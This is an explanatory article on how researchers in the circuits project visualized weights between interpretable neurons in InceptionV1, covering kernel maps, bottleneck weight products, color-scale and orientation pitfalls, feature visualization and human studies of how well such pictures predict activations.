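# Visualizing convolution weights between interpretable neurons in InceptionV1

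## What lies between two neurons in a convolutional network?

InceptionV1 is a neural network that classifies images by computing a score for each of a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) described the design, which achieved the best results of its year in the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest. The network is also called GoogLeNet, the name under which it entered the contest. It is old and small by current standards, with about 10,000 neurons, and its size is part of the reason researchers now study it.

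The circuits project began in March 2020 as a series of articles in the online journal Distill by researchers at OpenAI and outside collaborators. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying single neurons and the weights between them, whereas most work on interpretability looks for a simple account of what a whole network does. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, and the paper claimed that a person can read meaningful algorithms from them. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared this task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions. No programmer wrote the weights; training adjusted them until the classifications were correct. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that nothing in that process explicitly favored neurons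 that a person could understand.

In the slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the work into two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well at the time, with roughly 80% coverage of the early layers. In *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), the fullest attempt at the second step, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles.

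### Neurons, channels and weights

A photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Every layer turns a stack of grids into a new stack, and each grid is called a channel. In the circuits articles, a "neuron" means one output channel of a convolutional layer. Unlike a biological neuron, it has a value, called its activation, at every position of the grid. The grids in layer mixed3b are 28 by 28, so each neuron there has 784 activations for one photograph.

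The project concentrated on the five earliest layers: conv2d0 (64 neurons), conv2d1 (64), conv2d2 (192), mixed3a (256) and mixed3b (480). Together they have 1,056 neurons, each identified by its layer and number, as in mixed3b 345.

A convolution computes the new grids from the old ones. At each position it takes a small window of the earlier grids, multiplies every value in the window by a weight, and adds up the products. For neuron j at position p:

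z(p, j) = c(j) + Σ W[x, y, i, j] · a(p + (x, y), i)

The sum runs over every offset (x, y) within the window and every input channel i. Here a(p + (x, y), i) is the activation of the earlier neuron i at that offset from p, and c(j) is a constant, the bias. The network applies the same weights W at all 784 positions p, so a neuron that detects a curve in the top left corner of the image also detects it in the bottom right corner.

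The ReLU follows the convolution and replaces every negative z with zero, leaving positive values unchanged. This makes the signs of the weights in later layers easy to interpret. Because the ReLU's output is never negative, a positive weight can only raise the later neuron's input and a negative weight can only lower it. Olah and colleagues call these effects excitation and inhibition, after the terms for connections between nerve cells.

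W is a four-dimensional array, or tensor, whose axes are relative x, relative y, input channel and output channel. Software packages differ in the order of the axes. In the University of Toronto's *Lecture 6 Notebook*, which uses PyTorch, the output channel comes first. A convolution there with 5 input channels, 10 output channels and a 3×3 window has an array of shape 10 × 5 × 3 × 3, which holds 450 weights.

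In InceptionV1, the layer mixed3a passes 256 channels to mixed3b, and some mixed3b neurons have a 5×5 window. Each of these neurons therefore has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights connecting it to mixed3a. Only 25 of them connect it to any one mixed3a neuron. These 25 weights form a 5×5 grid and make up the entire direct connection between the two neurons.

### Why the first layer is easy to draw

Researchers have long published pictures of first-layer weights. A neuron in conv2d0 has a 7×7 window over red, green and blue, so it has 147 weights, three for each of 49 positions. A color image also needs three numbers per position, so the filter can be displayed as a tiny color picture after rescaling the weights to make zero a middle gray.

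Before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron's response to an image patch is the bias plus the sum of the products of weights and pixel values. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the response is largest for the patch proportional to the weights, so the filter viewed as an image shows the pattern its neuron responds to most strongly. In conv2d0, most filters show either a few parallel stripes, which make the neuron respond to edges at a certain angle, or two contrasting colors side by side. They are messier than the first-layer filters of many other networks.

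None of this works for mixed3b, where each position in the window has 256 numbers instead of the three that a screen can show as a color. Displaying three of the channels as red, green and blue would produce an arbitrary picture, because the channels are the outputs of other neurons and have no color of their own.

Fleuret's course slides, *Looking at parameters*, show that weights become hard to interpret as early as the second layer. For AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, he prints the first-layer filters as color images. For the second layer, which has 64 input and 192 output channels, he shows the first 15 input channels of the first 20 filters. These are 300 of the layer's 12,288 small grids, and a viewer cannot tell what any of the 15 channels represents. Olah describes first-layer weights, by contrast, as "contextualized automatically".

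### Weights and activations

Pictures of weights are easy to confuse with pictures of activations, which are much more common. Weights stay fixed once training ends. The 25 numbers between a given mixed3a neuron and a given mixed3b neuron are the same whether the photograph shows a dog or a bridge. Activations depend on the photograph, and a picture of them maps where in it a neuron fired. One neuron's contribution to another, in one image and at one position, is the weight times the earlier neuron's activation there. A large weight therefore shows how much the later neuron's input would change if the earlier neuron fired, but not how often the earlier neuron fires. Curve detectors, for example, fire at only about 10% of positions, according to *Curve Detectors*. Voss and colleagues took many of their methods for visualizing weights from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which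 had applied them to activations.

### Three obstacles

Voss and colleagues knew of nobody before the circuits project who had mapped the weights between hidden layers (those after the first) to meaningful algorithms. They suggest three obstacles that may have discouraged researchers.

One obstacle to interpreting a weight is missing context. Suppose the weight from channel 143 to channel 379 is 0.3 at the center of the window. A reader can't interpret that number without knowing what both channels detect. It is like an instruction in a compiled program that adds one register to another when nobody knows what either register holds. The project usually addressed this by representing each neuron with a feature visualization, an image optimized to make the neuron fire.

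Some connections are indirect. The two neurons may be several layers apart, or the architecture may place another operation between layers that look adjacent on a diagram. In either case, no single weight tensor in the stored model contains the connection, so drawing it requires computing it first.

The remaining obstacle is the number of weights. Between the neighboring layers mixed3a and mixed3b there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of neurons. Looking at one pair per second would take 34 hours, and the network has many more layers. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights first, and they admit that they do not know how much the many smaller ones matter.

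### Branches and bottlenecks

Indirect connections occur even between mixed3a and mixed3b. Both are Inception blocks, the unit from which most of the network is built. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains in *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* that four branches process the same input in parallel, and the block stacks their outputs into a single set of channels. One branch is a plain 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position separately. Two others start with a 1×1 convolution, followed by a 3×3 convolution in one and a 5×5 convolution in the other. The last applies max-pooling, which takes the maximum over a 3×3 window, and then a 1×1 convolution.

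The table below compares the branches of mixed3b, using the channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues list. The last column gives the number of values in a drawing of one neuron's connections to all 256 channels of mixed3a.

| Branch of mixed3b | Channels along the branch | Neurons | Numbers to draw per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 256 → 128 | 128 | 256 |
| 3×3 | 256 → 128 → 192 | 192 | 2,304 |
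| 5×5 | 256 → 32 → 96 | 96 | 6,400 |
| Max-pooling | 256 → 256 → 64 | 64 | 2,304, of which 256 can differ |

The 5×5 branch has a narrow middle layer, called a bottleneck, to save computation. A direct 5×5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need 614,400 weights. Going through 32 channels needs 8,192 weights for the 1×1 step and 76,800 for the 5×5 step, a total of 84,992, which is about a seventh as many.

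The bottleneck makes the weights harder to inspect. In this branch, the stored 5×5 weights connect mixed3b neurons to the 32 bottleneck channels, and no stored weight connects those neurons directly to neurons in mixed3a. Visualizing the bottleneck channels does not help much, because the bottleneck squeezes so much information into so few channels that, according to *Visualizing Weights*, they are often polysemantic, meaning that one channel responds to several unrelated things.

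The circuits team therefore multiplied the two steps together. Call the 1×1 weights U, from input channel i to bottleneck channel b, and the 5×5 weights V, from bottleneck channel b to output neuron j. The combined weight is

W[x, y, i, j] = Σ U[i, b] · V[x, y, b, j]

with the sum running over the 32 bottleneck channels. It follows from substitution. Each bottleneck channel is a weighted sum of mixed3a activations, and each mixed3b neuron takes a weighted sum of bottleneck channels, so writing the one inside the other and collecting the terms that belong to input i gives the formula. The biases drop out, since they do not depend on the input.

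Suppose an early neuron connects to a later one through two bottleneck channels, A and B. The early neuron has weights of 0.5 to A and −1 to B, and the later neuron has weights, at one position of its window, of 2 from A and −1 from B. The combined weight at that position is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. Half of that comes from the early neuron suppressing channel B, which would have suppressed the later neuron. This appears as excitation in the drawing.

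InceptionV1 has a ReLU after every convolution, including the 1×1 reductions, but the substitution omits the one in the middle. In the example, if channel B is already at zero, the early neuron cannot push it any lower, so only the route through A has any effect. Olah and colleagues acknowledge the omission and still find it useful to regard the result as a single low-rank weight matrix. "Low-rank" here means that at each of the 25 positions, a neuron's 256 weights must be a mixture of the same 32 patterns, the ones in U, so its 6,400 weights cannot all vary independently. In practice, the team usually obtained the combined weights by taking gradients through the model, with each nonlinear operation ignored or replaced by the closest linear one, instead of multiplying the arrays by hand. This also meant the team did not have to find out how the software stored each array.

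The choice matters because much of what the project studied sits behind a bottleneck. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. Every diagram of the weights between mixed3a and a mixed3b curve detector therefore shows the product W. Branch specialization seems to continue in later layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports examples in the 5×5 branches of layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using a newer method that separates the features mixed together in a layer's activations.

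Neurons in the max-pooling branch needed a different convention. Each has one weight per input channel, which the network applies to the largest of the nine activations in a 3×3 window. The circuits articles drew that weight nine times, as a uniform 3×3 square. The square shows the correct region and sign, but adding up its cells as in an ordinary convolution gives the wrong input. The later neuron receives the same input whether the earlier neuron fires at one position or equally strongly at all nine.

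## How does a map colored by sign show one connection?

A kernel map shows the 25 weights between a mixed3a neuron and a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b in their spatial arrangement. Each weight is one cell of a 5×5 grid, with one color for positive values and another for negative ones. The project uses "circuit" to mean a set of neurons and the connections among them. Olah and colleagues define a connection in a convolutional network as this whole grid, whereas in other kinds of network it would be a single number. Olah made the first versions of many of the weight diagrams while studying groups of similar early neurons, and Cammarata extended them for *Curve Circuits*.

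### From the weight tensor to a grid

To make a kernel map, one chooses a later neuron j and an earlier neuron i. As *Visualizing Weights* points out, fixing these two channels leaves a two-dimensional array, which ordinary plotting software can draw. For neurons behind a bottleneck, W is the product of the 1×1 and 5×5 weights.

A cell's offset (x, y) determines its place in the drawing, with x and y each running from −2 to 2. The cell for x = 1, y = −2 is one column to the right of the center and two rows above it, because image software counts rows downward. The center cell holds the weight for the earlier neuron's activation at the later neuron's position. A positive cell in the upper left therefore means the later neuron's input rises when the earlier neuron fires above and to the left of that position.

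Each cell stands for one position in a 28-by-28 grid of activations, and the earlier neuron at that position responds to a whole patch of the photograph, not a single pixel. The size of the map depends on the convolution's window. Layer conv2d1 has a 1×1 window, so its maps would have only one cell, and the project drew a single line between the two neurons instead.

The order of the two spatial axes needs checking because TensorFlow, which the team used to work with InceptionV1, stores the vertical axis before the horizontal one. A program that treats the first axis as x will flip the map across its diagonal, turning a vertical stripe into a horizontal one.

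The following map is invented but resembles some real ones. Five cells, each with a weight of 1, form an arc, and the other twenty each have a weight of −0.2.

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y = −1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| y = 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| y = 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y = 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

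The earlier neuron's contribution to the later neuron at position p is the part of the convolution that involves channel i:

contribution = Σ W[x, y, i, j] · a(p + (x, y), i)

with the sum running over the 25 offsets. In other words, one lays the map over the earlier neuron's activations, multiplies cell by cell, and adds. The next table gives the result for several patterns of firing, all at strength 1.

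| Where the earlier neuron fires | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Along the arc only | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Everywhere in the window | 5 × 1 − 20 × 0.2 | 1 |
| Everywhere except the arc | −20 × 0.2 | −4 |
| Along the same arc, one row lower | −5 × 0.2 | −1 |
| Along the arc rotated by 180 degrees | 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.2 | 1.4 |

Each negative weight is only a fifth as large as a positive one, but together the negative weights cancel most of the arc's effect when the earlier neuron fires everywhere. This is easy to miss in a drawing because the five strong cells stand out. The map therefore shows a connection that excites the later neuron most when the earlier one fires only along the arc, rather than whenever it fires a lot.

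Moving the pattern down by one row changes the contribution at position p from 5 to −1. The later neuron has the same weights at every position, so it now receives the 5 one row below p. Doubling the strength of the firing doubles every number in the table.

### Color and scale

A kernel map needs a color scale with a neutral shade, such as white, at zero. Each cell usually takes the color of its weight's sign at an intensity of |w|/m, where w is the cell's weight and m is the largest absolute weight. In the arc map m is 1, so the arc appears in full color and the other twenty cells in the opposite color at a fifth of full intensity.

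By default, plotting software often stretches the scale from the lowest value to the highest instead. The arc map runs from −0.2 to 1, so its neutral shade falls at 0.4. The weak negative cells then appear in full color and look as strong as the arc. The distortion is worse in a map whose weights range from 0.1 to 0.9. Its neutral shade falls at 0.5, so every cell below that value looks inhibitory although the map contains no negative weights.

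The colors used for positive and negative weights are a convention, which can vary even within one piece of software. In Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python, the bwr scale runs from blue for the lowest values to red for the highest, while the RdBu scale runs from red to blue. Swapping the two colors makes every excitatory weight look inhibitory, and vice versa, without changing the shapes, so a reader needs to check the key before interpreting a map.

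When a figure contains several maps, its maker must also decide whether to give each panel its own m, which is better for comparing shapes, or use one m for all the panels, which is better for comparing strengths. Suppose a second connection has the same arc with weights of 0.1 and −0.02. If each panel has its own m, the two maps look identical, although the first connection contributes 5 and the second only 0.5. If the panels share one m, the second map appears at a tenth of the first's intensity, and its arc may be hard to see.

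When each panel has its own color scale, every panel has at least one cell in full color, unless all its weights are zero. A figure with some uniformly pale panels therefore does not use separate scales. Readers who cannot tell how a figure is scaled can safely compare the signs and positions of cells across panels, but not the intensity of their colors.

Even with a shared color scale, the maps show only weights, and a connection's effect also depends on how strongly the earlier neuron fires. A weight of 0.1 from a neuron that fires at strength 100 adds 10 to the later neuron's input, whereas a weight of 1 from a neuron that fires at strength 2 adds 2. The first weight has five times the effect, but its cell is paler.

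### Which way up

In mathematics, a convolution pairs the weight at each offset with the input at the opposite offset:

Σ K[x, y] · a(p − (x, y))

Neural network libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow leave out this reversal. They compute the sum with a plus sign, which mathematicians call cross-correlation, but still call it "convolution". The two formulas give the same result if K[x, y] = W[−x, −y], so K is W rotated by 180 degrees. A slice of weights from these libraries can be plotted as a kernel map without rotation once its axes are in the right order, while weights from software that follows the mathematical definition need to be rotated by 180 degrees first.

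This mistake is especially misleading for maps of curves. A half turn changes an arc that bulges upward into one that bulges downward, and the mistaken map looks just as orderly as the correct one. A reader of the rotated arc map would expect the upside-down arc to contribute 5, when it contributes 1.4. The mistake also matters when the left and right sides of a map differ. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the circuits series, reports that many of the weights from conv2d2 to the neuron mixed3a 110 are excitatory on the left and inhibitory on the right, and a half turn would swap the sides. The error wouldn't be visible in a map that looks the same after a half turn, such as a positive center with a negative ring around it.

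Computing the map as a gradient avoids the problem. A gradient here is a set of derivatives, each of which measures how much the later neuron's input changes per unit of change in one earlier activation. Choose one position p for the later neuron, far enough from the border for the whole window to fit inside the grid, and differentiate its input with respect to the earlier neuron's activation at position q. The only term in the sum that contains a(q, i) is the one with offset q − p, so

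∂z(p, j) / ∂a(q, i) = W[q − p, i, j]

Each derivative goes at its position q on the earlier neuron's grid. With p at row 14 and column 14, this gives a 28×28 array that is zero outside a 5×5 block spanning rows 12 to 16 and columns 12 to 16. Inside the block, the cell at offset (x, y) from the center contains W[x, y, i, j]. This is the kernel map in its correct orientation. Software that stores the reversed weights gives K[p − q], which equals W[q − p], so the map is the same under either convention. The circuits team usually obtained its combined weights from gradients, which therefore determine the orientation of those weights too.

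The opposite procedure rotates the map by 180 degrees. One sets the earlier neuron's activation to 1 at a single position q and everything else to 0, then records how the later neuron's input changes at each position p. The values are still W[q − p], but they are now arranged by p, and the offset q − p decreases as p increases. The resulting map correctly shows which later positions a single firing affects, but a reader who mistakes it for a kernel map will get the directions backwards.

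The gradient has to be taken from z, before the later neuron's ReLU. The ReLU's slope is zero wherever its input is negative, so a gradient taken after it would be zero wherever the neuron is inactive. For neurons behind a bottleneck, the calculation must also leave out the ReLU in the middle, or the map will change from one photograph to the next.

### Two curve detectors

The curve detectors of mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. They get their main inputs from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues' illustration of the curve-to-curve connections links to four of the curve detectors in mixed3a (71, 81, 145 and 147) and four in mixed3b (330, 342, 379 and 385).

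When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the map contains a band of strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a search for "tangent curves". A short piece of a large curve resembles a small curve, so a photograph of a large curve that matches the band makes the early detector fire at positions all along it. The positive weights lie at those positions, and their contributions add up.

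The positive weights lie only along the band, which supports this interpretation. Curve fragments elsewhere in the window either add nothing to the later neuron's input or reduce it. If the neuron responded to any collection of small curves, the weights would probably be positive throughout the window, and a jumble of fragments would excite it as much as a continuous curve. The small negative weights probably act as they do in the arc example, where they remove most of the input from a pattern that makes the early neuron fire everywhere.

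When an early detector has a slightly different orientation, the positive weights still follow the curve, but they are often stronger on the side that the detector matches better. This fits the tangent interpretation, because a curve's direction changes along its length, so a small detector turned a few degrees will match one end better than the other. We would not expect this difference if the later neuron were simply excited by curves in general.

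When the early detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. A small curve that bends the wrong way lowers the later neuron's input at the same positions where one that bends the right way would raise it. Suppose the weights along the curve are 1 from the early detector of the same orientation and −1 from the opposite one. A pattern that makes both fire equally then adds nothing to the later neuron's input, though it would excite the neuron if there were only the excitatory connection. The inhibition makes the later neuron more selective about which way a curve bends. Maps for other neurons in the curve family show the same arrangement, rotated to each neuron's orientation.

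Using the word "curve" in these readings requires knowing what the two neurons detect. If the same map connected two texture detectors, it would mean that the later neuron responds to a curved strip of the texture that the earlier one detects.

### Before the ReLU

A kernel map lets us calculate the earlier neuron's contribution to z(p, j), the later neuron's input before its ReLU, from the earlier neuron's activations inside the window. For a direct convolution, the result is exact for every photograph. For the curve detectors, which sit behind a bottleneck, it may be wrong where the intermediate ReLU has set a channel to zero.

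A positive contribution doesn't always make the later neuron fire, because z also includes the bias and the contributions of all the other earlier neurons. If these add up to −200 at some position, a contribution of 50 raises the total to −150, and the output stays at zero. If they add up to −20, the same contribution raises the total to 30, and the neuron fires. Inhibition can also leave the output unchanged, because a contribution of −50 that lowers the total from −20 to −70 keeps the output at zero.

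The map can leave out information that matters a lot, as it does for the black-and-white detector in mixed3a. In earlier layers, neurons that respond to color mostly detect contrasts between near-complementary colors, such as blue and yellow. In mixed3a, some neurons instead compare a color with the absence of color, and the black-and-white detector responds to the absence of color. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colors. The circuits team summarized the computation as roughly NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR ...), meaning that the neuron fires unless a color detector does.

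A neuron cannot fire through inhibition alone, so a positive bias, smaller positive weights, or both must raise its total input above zero. The bias does not appear in any kernel map, and small positive weights are easy to overlook beside large negative ones.

A simplified version of the neuron has a bias of 2 and a weight of −1 from each of three color detectors. It outputs 2 when no color detector fires. If any one of them fires at strength 2, the total falls to zero, and so does the output. If all three fire at strength 2, the total is −4, and the ReLU again gives zero. Because the second and third colors don't change the output, the combination behaves like a logical OR, although the convolution only adds numbers.

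The neuron's maps would be nearly empty if a diagram included only excitatory connections. Including both signs also shows the large negative weights from the color detectors, which stop the neuron from firing. Whether an image is black and white is useful information for an image classifier, because black-and-white photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others, and a neuron deeper in the network responds to black-and-white portraits.

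## How do pictures of the neurons give the map a meaning?

The circuits team usually placed a feature visualization at each end of a kernel map, one for the earlier neuron and one for the later, to show what the two neurons detect. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explained how to make these pictures and published them for every channel of InceptionV1.

### From noise to a picture

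Feature visualization adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights using a fixed set of photographs. It starts from random noise and computes how much the neuron's activation would change with each pixel. It then changes every pixel slightly to raise the activation. After many repetitions, the noise has become an image that strongly activates the neuron.

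The quantity that the procedure raises is its objective. This can be the neuron's activation at a single position, but most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the activation of the whole channel:

objective = Σ a(p, j)

The sum runs over all positions p in neuron j's grid. Firing at any position raises the sum, so these pictures tend to repeat a feature many times.

The first layer shows why this works. For a conv2d0 neuron at one position, the derivatives of its input with respect to the pixels in its window are the 147 weights of its filter. Each step therefore adds a faint copy of the filter to the image, and the result is the same pattern as the filter displayed in color. In later layers, the ReLUs and pooling operations between the pixels and the neuron make the derivatives change with the image, and the pattern emerges only over many steps.

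One could instead search the dataset for photographs that make the neuron fire. The main argument for optimization is that it separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. Dogs' eyes usually appear in photographs with the rest of the face, so photographs may not show whether a neuron detects the eyes or the rest of the face. An optimized image should contain only what raises the neuron's activation.

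### Keeping out the noise

In practice, the plain procedure produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, even though the neuron responds strongly to it. These patterns seem related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. Pooling and convolutions that skip positions appear to be part of the cause, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but *Feature Visualization* does not give a full explanation.

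Getting a recognizable picture requires constraining the optimization, which is called regularization. One way is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes fine noise but also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. This favors patterns that still excite the neuron after small changes over patterns that must line up exactly with the pixel grid. The strongest constraint is a separate model that has learned what natural images look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't easily tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the added model.

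The pictures in the 2017 article generally used random movements and no learned model. Each took 2,560 steps. Before every step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusted the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies instead of the pixels, after scaling the frequencies to equal energy and removing the correlations between colors. This change of coordinates doesn't change the objective, but it affects which of many possible images the steps reach. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were not sure whether it only speeds up the process or also acts as a constraint. How a neuron's picture looks therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the neuron.

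### Several pictures of one neuron

A single picture can suggest too narrow a meaning. For neuron 143 of layer mixed4a, plain optimization gives an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* also shows a set of images that were optimized together to activate the neuron while differing from one another. Some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward. Their main common feature is the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the neuron generally support the reading that it detects this texture. One of them shows a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

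The pressure to differ comes from an extra term in the objective. For each image m, one first computes a table called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every pair of channels i and k in a layer:

G(m)[i, k] = Σ a(p, i) · a(p, k)

The sum runs over all positions p, so the entry is large when the two channels fire strongly in the same places. It makes no difference where in the image those places are. Moving the same texture to another corner therefore hardly changes the matrix, and the image does not count as a new one. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images:

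diversity = − Σ cos(G(m), G(n))

The cosine is 1 when two matrices are proportional and smaller otherwise. Because the term has a minus sign, maximizing it makes the images less alike, while the original objective ensures that they all still activate the neuron.

Pushing the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For example, a neuron in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball, but its diverse pictures do not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf balls or tennis balls.

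### Pictures as variable names

Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has to invent names for the values in its registers to keep track of them. *Visualizing Weights* describes feature visualizations as "automatic variable names" for neurons, because the same procedure gives an image for any neuron, even one nobody has studied. In a diagram, the image replaces an arbitrary number, such as 379, with a more meaningful symbol. The circuits team did not claim that it captures all of the neuron's behavior.

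A poor picture misleads the reader without changing the kernel map, just as a poor variable name misleads someone reading a program without changing what it computes. Suppose a later neuron has strong positive weights from mixed4a 143 in the upper half of its window. A reader who sees only the first picture would conclude that the later neuron responds to the top of a dog's head in that region, while a reader who also sees the diverse pictures would conclude that it responds to fur there.

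In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) had already used neuron pictures to label activations. According to the Google Research blog post of the same title that announced the article, the pictures of 2017 had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. For a given position in a photograph, Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons of a layer by how strongly they fired and put each neuron's picture next to its activation. They called this a semantic dictionary. A weight diagram is the same display with weights in place of activations. To make one, one chooses a later neuron, selects the earlier neurons with the largest weights to it, and puts each one's picture next to its kernel map.

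The labels could also be words, such as "floppy ear". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues against this because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. Word labels would give them all the same name. Other features may have no name in any language.

### One picture for each position

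Pictures can also replace the kernel maps. A kernel map shows one input channel's weights at every position. A single picture can instead combine the weights of all input channels at one position.

For a later neuron j and an offset (x, y), the weights W[x, y, i, j] form a list with one number for each input channel i. A mixed3b neuron in the 5×5 branch has 25 such lists of 256 numbers. For each list, one optimizes an image to raise the weighted sum

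Σ W[x, y, i, j] · a(q, i)

where the sum runs over the input channels and q is a position in the earlier layer. Because the combined weights of the 5×5 branch leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck, this is only approximately the amount that the offset (x, y) contributes to the later neuron's input when the earlier layer has those activations there. The picture therefore shows what the later neuron responds to at that place in its window. A 5×5 grid of pictures replaces 256 kernel maps.

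Feature visualization works for such combinations because its objective can be any weighted sum of neurons. For example, optimizing for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron together produces a black-and-white mosaic. *Visualizing Weights* also applies the technique to factors of the weights.

The grid also comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, where each cell shows the combination of neurons that fire at one position in a photograph. In the version for weights, each cell stands for a position in a neuron's window, and there is no photograph.

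The published example is a neuron that detects cars. The pictures at the top of its grid show features of car windows and those at the bottom show features of wheels, so the neuron broadly responds to windows above wheels. The arrangement matters because a neuron could also detect cars by responding to windows and wheels anywhere in its input, and then every picture would show a mixture of the two. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in mixed4c the same way. The next layer spreads that detector's car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

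A simplified car neuron has only two inputs and a window of three rows, with these invented weights:

| Row of the window | Weight from a car-window detector | Weight from a wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −0.5 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom | −0.5 | 1 |

Each column of numbers is a kernel map, and each row shows what one picture in the grid would depict. If car windows appear at the top and wheels at the bottom, both at strength 1, the neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car gives it −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

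The pictures do not show inhibition or how large the weights are. In the example, the picture for the top row would contain a car window and no wheel. It would look much the same if the weight from the wheel detector were 0 instead of −0.5, because a viewer cannot see what the optimization has kept out of an image. The kernel maps show this inhibition directly. The size of the weights is missing because multiplying both weights in a row by ten does not change which image gives the highest sum. Activation grids have the same problem, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed by making the area of each cell depend on the overall strength of the activations there.

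A clear picture is only weak evidence that the weights at a position have a coherent meaning. In *Feature Visualization*, random combinations of neurons also often produced interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons did.

The method fails when one position responds to several very different things. InceptionV1 has a neuron, mixed4e 55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Suppose a similar later neuron has, at one position, a weight of 1 from each of two detectors, one for cat faces and one for car fronts. A photograph of either a cat or a car would raise its input, but the optimization returns one image for the sum of both. That image may show only a cat, which hides the response to cars, or it may combine fur with shiny metal in a way that no photograph does. A viewer of the combined image could easily conclude that the neuron responds only when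 both are present. Several diverse images might reveal the two alternatives. The kernel maps show them separately because each input channel has its own map.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a picture is a good label for a neuron, a person who sees it should be able to predict which photographs make the neuron fire. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw a photograph that activated a neuron strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which was which. To help them, they also saw reference images for the neuron, either feature visualizations or other photographs from the extremes of its activation range.

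The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 neurons from nine layers. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 neurons. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with feature visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine that activate the neuron most, nine that activate it least | 82% | 92% |
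| Second | Nine that activate the neuron most, nine that activate it least | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One that activates the neuron strongly | 64% | 73% |

In the first experiment, participants without any reference images scored close to chance. The feature visualizations therefore contain information about the neurons, but the photographs helped more. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants did only slightly better on neurons the researchers had picked for their interpretability than on random ones, so an unlucky choice of neurons does not explain the low scores.

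The last row is the most relevant to weight diagrams, which often represent a neuron with one image. A single feature visualization raised accuracy to only 64%, even though the researchers made the test as easy as they could by always taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's range of activations. Photographs with more similar activations would presumably be harder to tell apart.

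Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images, which seems right for InceptionV1. The feature visualizations also depict an unusual state of the network, since they activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the images contained hardly any meaningful features.

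This first study did not test the argument that optimized images isolate causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested it with a second task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows which feature makes the neuron fire should choose the copy in which that feature is still visible.

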